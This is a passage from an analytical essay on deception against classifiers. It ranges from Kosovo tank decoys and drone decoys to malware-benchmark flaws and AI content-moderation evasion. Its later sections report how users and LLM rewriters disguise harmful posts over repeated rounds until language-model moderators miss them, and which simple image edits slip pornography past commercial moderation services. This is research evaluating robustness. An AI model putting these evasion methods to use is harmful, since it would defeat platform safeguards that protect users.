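| Wreck found | 26 | 14% |
| No wreck, but support from another source | 67 | 37% |
| Second report of the same hit | 19 | 10% |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 | 33% |
| Decoy | 9 | 5% |

NATO rejected 88 of the 181 reports. Only 9 of those, or about 10%, involved known decoys, while 19 were double counted and the remaining 60 lacked a second source. Across all target types, Grant reports just 25 decoys alongside 1,102 accepted strikes.

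The true number of decoys hit could be higher than nine. A bomb may leave little of a tank made from cartons, so some of the 60 unconfirmed targets, or even the 67 accepted ones, may have been decoys. In principle, anywhere from 9 to 136 of the reported strikes could have hit decoys. The review doesn't support a number near the top of that range, but it also doesn't show that decoys fooled NATO only nine times.

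At 15,000 feet, pilots can also mistake one real vehicle for another without anybody trying to deceive them. According to Barry, the surveyors found destroyed trucks and civilian vehicles at many places where pilots had reported a tank or armoured carrier. They thought it reasonable to assume that the pilots had misidentified some of these vehicles.

Bad weather mainly made pilots miss real tanks. Cloud covered at least half the sky 72% of the time, and the weather was good on only 21 of the 78 days. NATO called off 3,766 planned flights because of bad weather. Forests, villages and strict rules for identifying targets also made pilots miss tanks. Decoys, double counting and misidentified trucks made them report tanks that weren't there. Cloud can't directly explain an inflated claim, though it may have helped the Yugoslavs remove wrecks unseen.

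The same gap in the evidence makes it hard to score the pilots as classifiers. Excluding the 19 duplicates, they reported 162 separate tanks. At least 26 were real, and as many as 153 were if every unconfirmed report was correct. Their precision was therefore between 16% and 94%.

The number of tanks destroyed is also a poor measure of which side gained. As Haun points out, an air force that frightens the enemy into hiding its tanks will destroy few of them. But the Yugoslav forces didn't need their tanks to drive Albanians from their homes. They went from village to village in stolen civilian cars, which NATO's pilots weren't allowed to attack. Daniel and colleagues recommend judging deception by its benefit, and by that measure hiding worked for most of the campaign, regardless of the number of decoys.

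### Jones's rule

The Yugoslavs put containers of water inside some decoys so that the sun would warm the water and the decoys would look like vehicles to infrared cameras as well as to the eye.

R. V. Jones, a physicist who worked for British intelligence in the Second World War, turned this into a general rule. A fake is easier to detect when the observer examines it through several different channels at once. A telephone hoax works well because the caller has to imitate only a voice. (For the same reason, chaff, the foil strips that bombers drop to confuse radar, was most effective against radar on a single frequency.)

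Jones's best example was the naval mine. A minesweeping crew can set off a magnetic mine harmlessly by imitating a ship's magnetic field. The most successful mines went off only when they detected a magnetic field, a sound and a change in water pressure together, and Jones observed that anything producing all three is getting very like a ship.

A classifier can use the same principle. In the earlier example of 20 real vehicles and 80 decoys, the classifier flagged 95% of the vehicles and 60% of the decoys, and 28% of its alarms were right. Suppose the army adds two more sensors with the same rates and attacks only what all three flag. If their errors are independent, all three will flag a given decoy 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). They will flag about 17 decoys and 17 vehicles, so half the alarms will be right. But the army will miss about three real vehicles instead of one.

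The gain disappears if the sensors all make the same errors. Three cameras used to detect a long barrel will all be fooled by the same angled stovepipe, so the extra cameras add nothing. The gain therefore depends on how many different features the opponent has to imitate, and the number of sensors can be a poor guide to that.

Extra channels can even make matters worse when the opponent controls them. The Army manual adds this limit to Jones's rule, saying that a target is more likely to believe a deceiver who controls more channels. Suppose an analyst sees a 50% chance of a landing at site A, then receives a spy's message, an intercepted radio call and an aerial photograph of landing craft. Each seems four times as likely to appear if the landing really is at A. An analyst who treats them as independent multiplies 4 × 4 × 4 to get odds of 64 to 1, or a 98% chance. But if the enemy wrote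 the message, staged the call and built the craft, all three would have arrived whether or not the landing was at A, so the chance is still 50%.

The remedy is to check a channel that the opponent doesn't control, but checking can reveal the observer's position. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes making a fake radio call from a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk in January 2025. Knowing that Russian troops were listening, he pretended to be inside a trench and asked for help. Two minutes later, a Ukrainian drone detected two armed figures coming out of a bunker and searching the trench, apparently with a prisoner. The Russians were right not to rely on the radio alone, but their search showed the Ukrainians that they held the position.

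### What a decoy drone costs

Maurin has since founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in arguing for them. His clearest example is from Russia's air attacks, which since 2024 have included unarmed foam or wood drones alongside armed ones. These decoys carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly and makes them look like armed Shahed drones on a radar screen. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the swarms, but a Ukrinform report he links to puts the share at about 40%.

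He says these decoys cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Suppose Russia sends 50 armed drones and 50 decoys, and Ukraine, unable to tell them apart, fires one $500,000 missile at each. Ukraine would spend $25 million on missiles fired at decoys, at least 50 times what the decoys cost Russia.

Cheaper interceptors change the result. Ukraine's Sting drone costs about $2,500, so using one on each of the 50 decoys would cost $125,000. If the decoys cost $10,000 each, Russia would lose four times as much as Ukraine, and Ukraine would still spend less than Russia if it needed three Stings per decoy. If a decoy costs less than $2,500, Russia spends less even when one Sting is enough. Since $10,000 is only an upper limit on the price of a decoy, the published prices don't show which side loses more money.

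Comparing the price of a decoy with the price of an interceptor also leaves out what the interceptor protects. If the chance that a drone is armed is *p*, and an armed drone would do damage *D*, firing is worthwhile when *p* × *D* is more than the cost of the shot. With half the drones armed, a $500,000 missile is worth firing to prevent damage of more than $1 million. If nine in ten are decoys, the figure rises to $5 million. For a Sting, the corresponding figures are $5,000 and $25,000, so it makes sense to shoot at almost anything that might hit a building. (This assumes that every shot works and that the defender won't run out.)

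An air force with plenty of cheap ammunition may do better to accept false alarms than to try to avoid them. General John Jumper, who commanded the US Air Force in Europe during the Kosovo campaign, said his forces had "plenty of bombs for decoys", and that pilots attacked anything that looked like a real target because circling to make sure would have exposed them to enemy fire.

The harm Russia's decoys have done to Ukraine depends on how many of them Ukrainian crews shot at, which weapons the crews used, and how many armed drones got through as a result, so price differences alone can't show it. Maurin suggests that decoys can also overload or mislead automated classifiers, but he calls this his proposal, "not an observed result". He expects a classifier to recognise a decoy's signature once developers have trained it on confirmed examples.

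### Stripes, tyres and mannequins

In June 2026, RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reported that Russian military trucks had appeared with zebra stripes. Ukraine was using drones, including the American-made Hornet, to attack supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Photographs show the stripes, and a later one shows a truck with a swirling pattern. The purpose is less certain, but experts who spoke to RFE/RL think the paint is meant to confuse the software that helps drones find targets.

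Painting unfamiliar patterns on trucks could plausibly make a detector miss them. Geert De Cubber, of Belgium's military academy, said that patterns missing from a detector's training pictures would certainly affect its performance. Todd Humphreys, of the University of Texas at Austin, expects any one pattern to work only briefly, until engineers retrain the detector on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles. Neither said how many striped trucks a detector misses. Du and colleagues' printed patterns often worked less well outdoors, even though the researchers had designed them against a known detector, whereas whoever painted the trucks may have had no access to Ukraine's software.

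Humphreys notes that a person can also see through the disguise. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human authorises every strike. With the Hornet, an operator reportedly picks a target that the software may have flagged, and the drone then dives at it. If the stripes stop the software from flagging a truck, a busy operator may never look at it. But an operator who does look will more easily recognise it as military, because the civilian lorries on the same roads don't have zebra stripes.

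There is slightly better evidence for an older trick, laying car tyres across the wings of aircraft. Pictures from 2023 showed Russian military planes with tyres on their wings. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that with the tyres in place "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying" a plane. She was in a position to know, but she didn't say which models she meant or how often they failed.

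In the newest example, Miller (2026) reported in November, in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, that Russia had placed dummies in trenches. The suggestion that AI systems could mistake them for soldiers and waste ammunition on them is a prediction rather than a count of wasted shots.

Ukraine could measure part of the effect fairly easily by painting stripes on some of its own trucks, leaving others plain, flying drones over both in the same light and comparing how often its software flags each. Finding out whether the paint saves trucks in the war would also require knowing how many striped and plain trucks used the roads and how many of each came back. Russia has those numbers and Ukraine knows what its software flagged, but neither has much reason to publish.

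## Why does an opponent's past behaviour understate what it can do?

Ukraine's engineers could retrain their software on photographs of striped Russian trucks because Russia had already used the stripes. Records of past attacks don't include tricks that an opponent is saving for later, deceptions that worked so well that nobody noticed them, or methods that nobody had invented yet. A test set built from such records will usually make a classifier look better than it is.

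### When is a trick worth using?

Suppose an intelligence service controls a double agent, a spy whom the enemy still trusts. It can pass the enemy a false report through the agent today, but if the enemy sees through the report, the agent will no longer be useful. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, pointed out that cracked codes and new weapons pose the same problem, and worked out when a rational owner should risk losing such an advantage by using it.

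Axelrod illustrated the choice with a die. The published figures fit a game in which a player may cash in once, for twice the number showing, but must pay the number showing each time they pass. Cashing in on the first roll, whatever it is, earns $7 on average. Waiting for a three or higher earns $8.25, the most of any strategy. Waiting for a six loses $3, because the passes cost more than the six earns.

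The full model uses these quantities:

- the stake, which is how much depends on the present event
- the gain factor *E*, so that using the trick earns *E* times the stake
- the chance *Q* that the trick still works after use
- the chance *D* that the trick is lost in any round for some other reason, such as the enemy changing its equipment
- the cost of waiting, which is either nothing or the stake of each round the owner lets pass.

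The owner knows the present stake and how often each size of stake comes up, but not when the next big one will come. Axelrod showed that the best policy is then a threshold *t*: use the trick whenever the stake is above *t*, and otherwise keep it. (If today's stake helps to predict tomorrow's, the best policy may be more complicated.)

Let *p* be the chance that the stake exceeds *t*. Let *A* be the mean stake captured per round, counting rounds below the threshold as zero, and *B* the mean stake lost per round, counting rounds above it as zero. The trick is still usable next round if it escapes accidental loss and either stays unused or survives use, which has probability (1 − *D*)(1 − *p* + *pQ*). The value *V* of owning the trick is therefore

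*V* = *E* × *A* − *B* + (1 − *D*)(1 − *p* + *pQ*) × *V*

and solving for *V* gives

*V* = (*E* × *A* − *B*) / (*D* + (1 − *D*)(1 − *Q*)*p*)

If waiting is free, *B* drops out.

Suppose stakes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with *D* = 0.05 and *Q* = 0.2. Then *p* = 1 − *t*, *A* = (1 − *t*²)/2, *B* = *t*²/2, and the bottom line is 0.81 − 0.76*t*. The table gives the trick's value for *E* = 3.

| Threshold | Value if waiting is free | Value if each unused round costs its stake |
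|---|---|---|
| 0 (always use it) | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| 0.30 | 2.35 | 2.27 |
| 0.44 | 2.54 | 2.34 |
| 0.50 | 2.62 | 2.33 |
| 0.70 | 2.75 | 1.87 |
| 0.90 | 2.26 | −0.95 |

Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives best thresholds of about 0.70 and 0.44. We can check these because, at the best threshold, the owner should be indifferent between using the trick and keeping it. Using it earns 3*t* now but lowers the chance of still having it next round by 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. If waiting loses nothing, 3*t* = 0.76 × 2.75, so *t* is 0.70. If waiting loses the stake, using the trick also saves *t*, so 4*t* = 0.76 × 2.34 and *t* is 0.44.

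A rational owner who loses nothing by waiting leaves the trick unused in 70% of rounds. This is true for any value of *E*, because a larger gain raises the trick's value today and its value later by the same proportion.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, applied a version of the model to secret ways into computer systems. They argue that in international politics the most important events matter far more than typical ones, which makes waiting even more worthwhile. For example, suppose a die roll sets the stakes, *D* and *Q* are as before, and waiting carries no penalty. If the stakes equal the number rolled, the owner should use the trick on a five or a six. If the stakes double with each face, from 1 to 32, the owner should use it only on a six.

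### What quiet days leave out

Suppose a defender builds a test set from days when the stakes were below 0.70, and a classifier catches 95% of the attacks in it. None of those attacks used the saved trick, so the 95% doesn't measure how well the classifier detects it. In the free-waiting example, days with higher stakes make up only 30% of all days but 51% of the total stakes.

Records from the important days are better, but in this example each use of the trick has an 80% chance of making it stop working. By the time the defender adds the trick to the test set, the opponent can usually no longer use it, and the test set won't include the opponent's next trick.

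Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their own vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low or moderate. In 1979, Axelrod suggested that leaders may be most overconfident in predicting their opponents just when the stakes get large. A long run of correct predictions about minor events could easily encourage this overconfidence.

It's less clear how closely real opponents follow the model. Axelrod and Iliev discuss four cases, including Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. The worm relied on four secret software flaws, any of which somebody might have found and fixed, so the attackers had good reason to hurry. Another case doesn't fit the model. In 2010 China cut off exports of rare-earth metals to pressure Japan, which had detained a Chinese trawler captain. Japan released the captain within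 three days, but importing countries then invested in other suppliers, and Axelrod and Iliev think China used this power too early.

Axelrod and Iliev estimated the stakes and the other quantities after the event, so their cases illustrate the model more than they test it. But a tester needs only the weaker claim that some opponents hold something back, and software flaws do seem to go unnoticed by others long enough to make that possible. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that other people independently rediscovered only 3–5% of the flaws found in two popular browsers over three years.

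### The foil that both sides held back

In the Second World War, Britain and Germany both held back chaff. A strip of foil cut to half a radar's wavelength returns a strong echo, and a cloud of strips can hide a whole formation of bombers. In early 1942 British researchers worked out how to drop the strips in bundles, under the code name Window. German scientists tested their own version at about the same time. Both air forces waited more than a year to use it. According to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, the British feared that the Luftwaffe would copy Window for raids on Britain, and the Germans had similar fears about the RAF.

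The RAF finally dropped Window over Hamburg in July 1943. German searchlights wandered across the sky, anti-aircraft guns fired at random or not at all, and night fighters couldn't find the bombers. On the first night the RAF lost 12 of 791 aircraft, or 1.5%. If the Germans had tested their radars on recordings of every earlier British raid, they would have found no sign of the problem. They knew about it from their own trials, but their crews were still unprepared.

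British leaders disagreed about the delay. Professor Lindemann, the government's leading scientific adviser, warned that Germany would quickly copy Window and could start a new Blitz. Fighter Command and Anti-Aircraft Command, which had to defend Britain, also opposed using it. But Arthur Harris's Bomber Command was suffering losses it could barely sustain, and Harris eventually won approval to use Window.

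With hindsight, the case for waiting looks weaker, because the British were hiding an idea the Germans already had. The Luftwaffe used its own foil from October 1943, including in raids on London in early 1944, but it had few bombers left and British fighters often found them anyway. The Luftwaffe did better at Bari in Italy, where its foil deceived Allied radars. By then, however, Fighter Command had newer radars that it expected to cope with foil, so the results from 1944 can't show what German foil would have done to Britain's older radars in 1942.

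In Axelrod's formula, an owner waits because using the trick may spoil it. The British waited because using Window might teach the enemy to do the same, a reason the formula doesn't include. They had a better reason to wait because the harm they risked from this was falling as the new radars arrived. If the harm had been fixed, delay would have done little to avoid it, since Britain would have faced it whenever it used Window.

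### Attacks recorded as harmless

Even a trick that an opponent uses every day may be missing from the data, because an attack that nobody detects is recorded as harmless or not recorded at all. People who label photographs make the same mistake when they miss a hidden tank. Whaley's collection of battles has the opposite gap, because historians tend to miss deceptions that failed.

Suppose 10,000 cases include 1,000 attacks. The defenders notice 900 of them and miss the other 100, so the benchmark labels those 100 as harmless, along with the 9,000 cases that really are. Engineers then compare two classifiers. Each catches 855 of the 900 known attacks and wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 truly harmless cases. Classifier A catches none of the 100 missed attacks, and classifier B catches 80.

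| | A, as measured | A, in truth | B, as measured | B, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 95% | 85.5% | 95% | 93.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Precision | 90.5% | 90.5% | 83.4% | 91.2% |

B is better, but the benchmark counts its 80 extra catches as false alarms, so a buyer who trusted the scores would choose A. Retraining B on the same labels would teach it to let the hidden attacks through.

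Research on malware, or malicious software, has this problem because most of its labels come from antivirus products. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) labelled an Android app harmless if no product on the scanning service VirusTotal had flagged it, and malicious if at least four had. They left out apps flagged by one to three products, about 13% of the collection they drew on. This is a sensible way to avoid wrong labels, but it also removes apps that antivirus products disagree about, which may be some of the hardest to classify.

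Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, measured part of what such labels miss. Over 64 weeks, they found 6,315 files that about 70 antivirus products had all passed at first, but that at least five unrelated products flagged when VirusTotal scanned them again a month or more later. Their classifier's area under the ROC curve was 0.997 on an ordinary test set, but fell to 0.954 when these files replaced the ordinary malware. The chance that it would rate a random harmless file as more suspicious than a random malicious one therefore rose from 0.3% to 4.6%.

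Joyce and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test to 0.57 on the harder one. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because precision depends on the share of files that are malicious, which was half in the ordinary test and 2% in the harder one. A fairer comparison is with a test on malware from 75 families (groups of closely related programs) that were absent from the training data. The classifier scored 0.90 on that test, even though fewer than 1% of the files were malicious. So malware that had fooled the antivirus products was harder for the classifier to detect than malware that was merely from unfamiliar families.

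Somebody eventually caught all 6,315 of these files. Any malware that still fooled every product would be labelled harmless in the benchmark, and nobody knows how much there is. Discovery can take a long time. Stuxnet went undetected for 17 months, and Axelrod and Iliev cite an average of 312 days for attacks that exploit a previously unknown software flaw.

### Training on the past, testing on the future

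Engineers often shuffle cases before dividing them into training and test sets. If the cases span several years, the classifier trains on some attacks newer than those it is tested on. This matters a great deal for malware, because one member of a family can help a classifier recognise the rest. Shuffling puts a relative of almost every malicious test file into the training set, but in use the classifier will also encounter new families.

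Pendlebury and colleagues measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They re-ran two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, first on shuffled apps, then by training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from 2015 and 2016. They scored each detector by F1, which combines precision *P* and hit rate *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and is high only if both are high. The table also shows the results when 90% of the apps in both training and testing were malicious, instead of a realistic 10%.

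| | DREBIN, 10% malicious | MaMaDroid, 10% malicious | DREBIN, 90% malicious | MaMaDroid, 90% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Time-ordered | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

When 10% of the apps are malware, putting them in time order lowers DREBIN's score by about a third and MaMaDroid's by more than half. When 90% are malware, as in the last row, the scores barely fall, but these high scores are not evidence that the detectors still worked, because a program that called every app malicious would score 0.95 on that test.

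In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the study to 259,230 apps from a five-year period and again found that performance could fall by up to half under realistic testing. The decline was smaller for Windows programs and PDF files.

*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), the newest large study, covers a longer period. It trained six kinds of detector on Android apps from 2013 and tested them on apps up to 2025. When the detectors examined an app's files without running it, their average F1 was about 0.90 on apps from 2014, 0.41 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 0.32 on apps from 2018 to 2025.

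Opponents didn't cause all of this decline. Kamol and colleagues found that harmless apps had changed more since 2013 than malicious ones, probably because Android and its programming tools had changed. An outdated threshold may also explain part of the decline. One detector's F1 fell from 0.92 in 2014 to 0.36 in the latest period, but its area under the ROC curve fell only from 0.98 to 0.84. The detector could still rank apps fairly well, so moving the threshold might recover some of the lost F1.

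Retraining helps, but how much depends on the method. Kamol and colleagues tried two methods that updated the detectors with 400 newly labelled apps a month. With the same kind of features, one method's score fell from 0.96 in 2014 to 0.71 in the latest period, and the other's fell from 0.92 to 0.21. The new labels also came from antivirus products, so neither method could learn about malware that all of those products had missed.

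Testing in time order doesn't make results comparable, either. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) ran five detectors on two collections of apps from the same years, both following the earlier advice on time order and base rates. All five consistently did better on the same collection. One likely reason is that this collection counted an app as malicious only if at least 15 antivirus products had flagged it, while the other required four.

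Results for a detector called CL-Malware vary in a similar way. *MARD* (2026) reports that its accuracy on apps from 2021 was 71.4%, while *Moirae* (2026) reports 61.5%. Both papers propose replacing such detectors with language models that reason about what an app does. The *Moirae* system kept an accuracy of about 87–92% on apps from 2017 to 2021 without training on older apps, although its hit rate fell to about 77% on the 2021 apps. This is promising, but the test probably wasn't truly time-ordered, because a language model used in 2026 is likely to have read text written after 2021, including reports on that malware.

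### Old tricks that still work

Past data can still be a good guide to much of what a classifier will later receive. In Joyce and colleagues' collection, 12 of 6,787 malware families accounted for 34% of the malicious files, and their classifier remained very accurate on files that appeared up to 12 weeks after its training data ended. *AsmRAG* (2026) reports a similarly mild decline over a longer period, with an older detector's F1 falling from 0.948 on files from mid-2023 to 0.905 on files from the second half of 2024. Chow and colleagues also heard from industry partners that old malware still circulates years after it first appeared.

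Axelrod's model can explain why many attackers don't wait. For criminals who steal credit card details, one day is worth about as much as another, so they should use a new method at once and for as long as it works. Some targets are also slow to protect themselves. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study in which about 30% of published software flaws were still unpatched after a month. If the chance *Q* that a trick survives use rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the best threshold when waiting carries no penalty falls from 0.70 to 0.37.

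Attackers also have reason to use a trick early if they may soon lose it anyway. If *D* rises from 0.05 to 0.5, with *Q* back at 0.2, the best threshold falls to 0.23. Defenders can therefore discourage hoarding by paying people to find and report flaws, though in Axelrod and Iliev's version of the model, attackers then make earlier use of the flaws they have.

Chaff also remained useful after the enemy had seen it. After Hamburg, the Germans modified their radars and directed fighters to wherever the chaff was thickest, since the bombers were likely to be there. Modern radars can filter out chaff because it slows down almost as soon as it leaves the aircraft. Pilots respond by flying across the radar beam, which makes the aircraft's own speed harder to measure, or by bouncing a jamming signal off the chaff. British warships used chaff heavily in the Falklands War in 1982, and military aircraft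 still carry it.

If most attacks are routine, a classifier tested on old data may stop most attacks and still fail to prevent most of the damage. Suppose an opponent makes 990 routine attacks that each do one unit of damage, and 10 attacks it had held back that each do 100. A classifier that stops all the routine attacks and none of the others has a hit rate of 99%, but prevents slightly less than half of the damage.

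## How well does automated moderation hold up when users try to evade it?

People who post forbidden material online usually have little reason to hold back a trick that works, and they can keep trying until they find one. But unlike an attacker in a laboratory, they have to keep their posts understandable to the people they want to reach.

### Matching known files and classifying new ones

Large platforms use two main tools. The first, fingerprint matching, looks for copies of files that moderators have already banned. A program reduces each banned image or video to a short code, called a hash or fingerprint, and compares it with the code of every new upload. The simplest fingerprints change completely if a single pixel changes, so they find only exact copies. Perceptual fingerprints stay nearly the same when someone shrinks or recompresses a file.

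A platform that uses perceptual fingerprints has to decide how similar two fingerprints must be to count as a match. Suppose a fingerprint consists of 64 ones and zeros, and each digit has an even chance of differing between unrelated files, so that they differ in about 32 places. If the platform accepts up to 8 differences, an unrelated file has about a 1 in 3.6 billion chance of matching a particular banned video. With 10 million uploads a day, that is about one innocent upload blocked a year. Accepting up to 16 differences would catch more heavily edited copies, but it would also block about 390 innocent uploads a day. A real list contains many banned files, which would increase the number of false matches.

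Matching can't find anything that isn't on the list, such as a new video from the same terrorist group. It also ignores context, since a clip has the same fingerprint whether a recruiter or a historian posts it.

The second tool is a classifier, which estimates from a post's content whether it breaks the rules. It can catch new material but often fails on material unlike its training examples. It also tends to cause more false alarms than matching, because many harmless posts resemble forbidden ones.

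### The Christchurch video

In March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook Live. Facebook's classifiers didn't flag the broadcast. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, Rosen's account for the company, explains that the classifiers would have needed large numbers of similar videos to learn from, and such events are rare. They would also have had to tell real shootings from video games, because reviewers might miss a real attack if thousands of game streams were flagged too.

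The live broadcast had fewer than 200 views, and no one reported it until 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video after about 4,000 views, but by then at least one user had saved a copy and shared it elsewhere.

Sonderby's *Update on New Zealand* says Facebook then fingerprinted the original so that its systems would automatically remove similar copies. In the first 24 hours, the company blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more after users had posted them. It found more than 800 visually distinct versions, which it shared with other firms through a common database.

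Some of those versions came from a core group who kept re-editing the video to defeat the matching. Others came from people who had filmed a television or recorded their own screen without meaning to evade anything. Facebook added audio matching, which can recognise a copy that looks different but has the same soundtrack. Rosen contrasts the video with official propaganda from groups such as ISIS, which news organisations don't rebroadcast and few people re-share. Matching had worked well on that propaganda, but this didn't predict how it would perform on a video that thousands of people were copying in different ways.

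Facebook reported 1.5 million copies and blocked 1.2 million of them, or 80%, at upload. That percentage overstates the detection rate if Facebook missed any copies, because the total includes only those it found. If another 300,000 stayed up unnoticed, the company would have blocked 67% at upload, and if another 1.5 million did, it would have blocked 40%.

The figure also counts uploads, not people. If a user tries ten versions and only the tenth gets through, the figure records nine blocked uploads and one posted. That looks like a 90% success rate for the platform, even though the user succeeded in posting the content. Persistent evaders can therefore raise the share of uploads blocked.

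A high overall blocking rate can also hide poor performance on edited copies. If 1.1 million of the 1.5 million copies were unedited and Facebook blocked them all, its total of 1.2 million blocked copies would include only 100,000 of the 400,000 edited ones, or 25%. Facebook didn't publish the actual breakdown.

### Can the audience still read it?

People who expect a filter to remove certain words often replace them with misspellings, emoji or code words, a practice known as algospeak. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) studied how heavily an evader can disguise a message before readers can't understand it either. They wrote 20 short sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and altered each with seven kinds of disguise at five strengths, producing 700 items. Seven language models judged whether each item contained misinformation and also served as stand-ins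 for readers by trying to reconstruct the original words.

For each model and disguise, the researchers estimated how many words had to be altered before the model missed most of the items, and how many before it could no longer reconstruct most of them. The table gives the median across the seven models for five of the disguises.

| Disguise | Altered words before most items escape detection | Altered words before most items lose their meaning | Models that lost the meaning first |
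|---|---|---|---|
| Code words | 2.2 | 0.8 | 7 of 7 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 | 7 of 7 |
| Paraphrase | 4.3 | 0.8 | 7 of 7 |
| Abbreviations | 4.6 | 4.1 | 5 of 7 |
| Respelling as another real word | 4.0 | 4.6 | 3 of 7 |

The other two disguises, phonetic spellings and misspellings that don't form a real word, mostly failed to get past the detectors, even with five altered words.

The evader's limit held in every model for code words, emoji and paraphrase, because messages became unreadable before they stopped being flagged. It failed for respelling in four models, which could still read items they no longer flagged. The numbers are rough because they come from curves fitted to six points each, and some of the curves fit badly. The paper also gives two different detection thresholds, 2.7 and 3.7, for one model on code words.

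The bigger weakness is that no people took part. The reading test was also strict, requiring a model to recover the original words almost exactly. A person can often get the point of a sentence without knowing which word the writer replaced. Evaders might therefore be able to disguise their text more heavily than the table suggests and still be understood by human readers.

Readers who share slang can tolerate more still. Fillies and colleagues describe the evader's aim as choosing the amount of disguise *d* that maximises

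*U*(*d*) × (1 − *D*(*d*))

where *U* is the share of the audience that understands the message and *D* is the chance that the filter catches it. The next table applies this formula to invented numbers for two audiences, strangers and a group that knows the code.

| Altered words | Chance of passing the filter | Strangers who understand | Group members who understand | Strangers reached | Group members reached |
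|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 98% | 4% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 20% | 95% | 5% | 24% |
| 3 | 55% | 10% | 90% | 5.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 5% | 80% | 4% | 64% |

Disguising a message barely helps an evader reach strangers, but it makes the message almost 13 times as effective within a group that knows the code. That group is probably much smaller than the public. On average, a plain message sent to a million strangers would reach 50,000 of them, while a heavily coded one sent to a group of 1,000 would reach 640. The need to keep messages readable to strangers therefore protects a platform more against mass disinformation than against a small network trading drugs or planning violence. An evader can teach the code to more people, but the moderators may then learn it too.

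### Rewriting until a post gets through

To make the coded sentences, the researchers asked GPT-4o, one of the detectors, which words mattered most and altered those first. They didn't revise a sentence based on whether its disguise had worked. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an evader revises a post after each rejection. They started with 5,002 posts from Chinese platforms that had escaped moderation until users reported them. These covered pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and adverts meant to draw users to other sites.

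The researchers sorted the posts into 229 groups, each containing posts with similar meanings and disguises. For each group, a language model wrote a rewriting strategy, applied it to every post, and revised it over 12 rounds based on what the moderator caught. Another copy of the model judged whether each rewritten post still conveyed its harmful meaning. A rewrite counted as a success only if it passed the moderator and stayed readable.

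Seven leading language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, acted as moderators. On average, they missed 38.4% of the original posts and 80.3% of the same posts rewritten to evade detection. The 38.4% is higher than it would be for ordinary forbidden posts, because all of the originals had already evaded a platform's moderation once. Disguise succeeded least often for abusive posts (62.5%) and most often for pornographic ones (91.7%).

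The result depends heavily on which model does the rewriting. The researchers tried three against the same moderator, Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Model doing the rewriting | Posts that got through and stayed readable |
|---|---|
| None (original posts) | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 73.0% |

GPT-5.5 refused, gave a warning or produced a harmless version for 79.5% of the requests to rewrite posts. A tester who used only GPT-5.5 would have found that rewriting made posts less likely to get through, and might have concluded that the moderator was strong. Even Qwen's rewrites did barely better than the unchanged posts. The main study used only DeepSeek, and its 80.3% figure might have been higher with a better rewriter.

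People checked a sample of rewrites that had passed the moderators. Of 272 that the judging model called readable, they agreed on 228 (84%). Of 166 that it had rejected as unreadable, they thought 128 (77%) were still harmful. Jian and colleagues conclude that their success rate is a conservative lower bound, but this doesn't quite follow. If the same proportions hold for the seven leading models, the success rate by human judgment is between 67% and 83%. It is near 83% only if almost every other rewrite had also passed the moderator, but even 67% is far above 38.4%.

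The simulated evader also had an advantage over most real users because it received the moderator's reasons as well as its decision. To test how much evasion depends on such feedback, the researchers gave rewrites developed against one moderator, unchanged, to another. Between 49% and 55% got past the second moderator. With GPT-5.5 as the moderator, 32% of the original posts got through, compared with 49–53% of rewrites developed against other moderators and 73% of those developed against GPT-5.5 itself, so roughly half of the increase required no access to the target moderator.

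More training on ordinary data did little to help. The researchers trained three smaller models on 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform. The attack success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for one and rose slightly for the other two.

### Simple changes to images

An evader may not need to adapt to a classifier to get past it. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) sent about 600,000 queries to commercial image-moderation services run by Amazon, Google and OpenAI. They used seven simple edits, such as blurring and removing colour, that anyone can make without knowing how a service works. To compare the services, they counted how often an edit to one of 1,000 pornographic images changed a service's decision from unsafe to safe.

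| Edit | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing colour | 1.8% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| Swapping colour channels | 3.1% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Inverting colours | 44.0% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| Random black and white specks | 45.5% | 31.7% | 30.4% |

The first three edits come in only one strength. For the specks, the researchers used the strongest version that kept a similarity score of at least 0.6, where 1 means the images are identical.

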